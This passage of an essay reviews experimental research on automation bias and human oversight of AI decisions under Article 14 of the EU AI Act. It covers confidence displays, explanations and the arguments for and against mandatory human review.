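Unpaid participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it (9.2% against 27.5%). Some participants with AI must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

The experiment in the first two rows also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on average. Unpaid participants with AI averaged 75.9 and were right 10% of the time. Among paid participants, access to AI raised confidence from 37.7 to 73.5, which fits the near doubling reported in the abstract.

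Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost an average of half a cent. Payment helped somewhat, because it reduced the average number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and made them follow wrong advice less often.

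These results overstate the danger of ordinary use, because it is sensible to trust a usually reliable tool and the participants had no warning that this one would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that is mostly right. An overseer under Article 14 would also normally have some evidence to check, such as a job application or a scan.

### Professionals with the evidence in front of them

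*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong advice affects radiologists who can also see the evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

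The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so right suggestions may have caused part of the gap by helping readers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated and that the figures cannot be generalized directly to practice.

The results also raise doubts about relying on a second person, as the rule on remote identification does. If two people each corrected wrong suggestions as rarely as the inexperienced radiologists, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 64% of those cases (0.802²). For two people who did as well as the very experienced group, the figure would be 30%. Seeing the same suggestion would probably make their errors coincide more often, which would raise both figures.

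A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers rated it "unremarkable" only 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% when they read without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern supports the Act's requirement that overseers be competent.

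Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts were good at telling errors from correct ratings, with an AUROC of 0.77, but rarely revised their own ratings. They detected 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

People can also trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams failed to use correct advice on 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped, and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors.

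### Telling reviewers how far to trust an answer

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 272 members of the public, who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of 40 cases. The researchers chose its eight mistakes so that its stated confidence was misleadingly high on four and suitably low on the other four. The last two columns of the table compare people's odds of following those mistakes with the odds in the group that saw only the AI's answer.

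| Information shown | Average score | Odds of following a confident mistake | Odds of following a doubtful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Answer and confidence in it | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Only the last two groups scored significantly better than people without AI. Stating the model's overall accuracy did not help people decide which answers to doubt, because the figure was the same for every case. The model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases helped when they were suitably low, but when they were misleadingly high, people followed the model's mistakes more often than if they had seen no figure. This is a good reason to recalibrate a model before showing anyone its confidence.

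Even the best group got only about one more case right than the AI did alone. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that overseers rarely get.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same experiment to physicians and call the AI's record on similar cases especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. On those cases, showing the record did less harm than showing the confidence figure, but the difference was not significant, and showing the record did more harm than showing the answer alone.

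Better calibration doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which people did better when the displayed confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation is that people have information the model doesn't, so a score that is right on average can be wrong for the cases a particular person feels sure about. The remedy would be multicalibration, which here means making the scores calibrated at each level of that person's own confidence.

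Explanations have had very different effects on different tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and logic questions from a law school entrance test, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on 60% of the questions in both tasks.

| Task and information shown | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
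|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected 30 of 80 wrong answers when they saw a probability for each option, but only 13 of 80 when they saw an explanation. This is limited evidence against explanations, because the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055) and the two groups had different AI models, so they faced different mistakes. On the logic questions, people corrected more wrong answers with explanations than with probabilities, and the differences were clearly significant. A verbal argument is probably easier to check step by step than a description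 of a visual pattern.

An explanation can also reassure people without making their judgments more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

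Evaluative AI, which lays out the evidence for and against each option instead of defending one, is more promising. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI help to report illegal online content. The AI's errors reduced their accuracy less with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations, but they decided faster with conventional explanations when the AI was right.

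### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot simply copy it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation, although confidence went up.

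Participants saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have done better to copy it. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less often they switched to a conflicting answer from the AI. Answering first may have made them stubborn, but the experiment can't show this because everyone answered first.

Doctors who judge first can still defer to AI afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI output showed something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only their confidence.

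Reviewers can also answer parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions a model was unsure about, the kind that a deferral system sends to people. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the 46 questions the model got right but gave no significant benefit on the 76 it got wrong. Answering sub-questions did not produce this imbalance.

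### When a team can beat both its members

Human review, like a model's revision of its own answers, raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. On the logic questions with explanations, people followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, so they scored 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%. Cohen and colleagues did not test people alone on these questions. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would score 85%, which is worse than the AI alone. At these rates, review raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time. People might follow a better AI more readily, which would raise that limit.

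Nalisnick and colleagues study two other kinds of team. In one, software delegates cases, as in the breast-screening tests. In the other, it combines the person's answer with the model's. They assume that both the person and the model are calibrated, at least on average within some groups of cases.

When software delegates cases, the team provably makes as few mistakes as possible only if the software can tell whether the person or the model is better on each case. Such a team beats both its members if each is better on some cases. Telling these cases apart is difficult because people often have information that the software lacks.

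Suppose a hiring model is right about 80% of applicants. A recruiter knows the former employers of half the applicants, and is right about 95% of those applicants and 55% of the others, or 75% overall. If the software that assigns decisions has no data on which employers she knows, it can compare only the overall rates, so it leaves every decision to the model. Assigning her the applicants whose former employers she knows would raise accuracy to 87.5%. Under Article 14, she could override the model on those applicants, but to reach 87.5% she would also have to accept its decisions on the rest.

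Combining the model's answer with the person's makes better use of what only the person knows. One method multiplies the model's odds by a measure of how informative the person's answer is. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of being suitable, which is odds of 2.33, and the recruiter says no. If she says no to 20% of suitable applicants and 90% of unsuitable ones, the odds become 2.33 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.52, a chance of 34%.

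Some information is still lost, because a single "no" doesn't show whether she was almost certain or only leaning that way. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined probability therefore generally does not preserve the person's own calibration.

The multiplication also assumes that the recruiter and the model make their errors independently. If both rely on the same CV, the multiplication counts the same evidence twice and gives a probability that is too extreme. On everyday photographs, where people and models judged the same images, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions. In a test on skin lesions, the best-calibrated model did give the best combined predictions when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the model saw only the image.

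These proofs don't cover the arrangement Article 14 mainly concerns, in which a person sees the AI's output and then decides. But they suggest that review is most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks.

### For and against mandatory review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight such policies require. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. For instance, a welfare office could deploy a system that wrongly refuses many claims and defend it by pointing to the clerk who signs each refusal.

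The experiments support much of the first argument, but they do not show that review is useless. Even the inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions. Green himself cites a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Human review can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. It can make a named person with the authority to reverse a decision answerable for it. It lets an official consider circumstances that no general rule covers, which Green recognises as part of the case for human discretion. It also lets reviewers use local knowledge. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a doctor who has cared for a patient for years knows things that are unavailable to an AI system.

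Human review is probably most useful in appeals. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a person intervene. A refused applicant can explain that a debt on their record belongs to someone else, which gives the reviewer information the system never had. A clerk who approves hundreds of refusals a day sees only the data the system used and may have little time to look for mistakes.

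Green would shift responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The agency could get some of that evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its staff catch, much as Dratsch and colleagues did. Public approval would take time and suits government bodies better than the private employers and banks that Article 14 also covers. Those employers and banks could still run the same test on their own reviewers.
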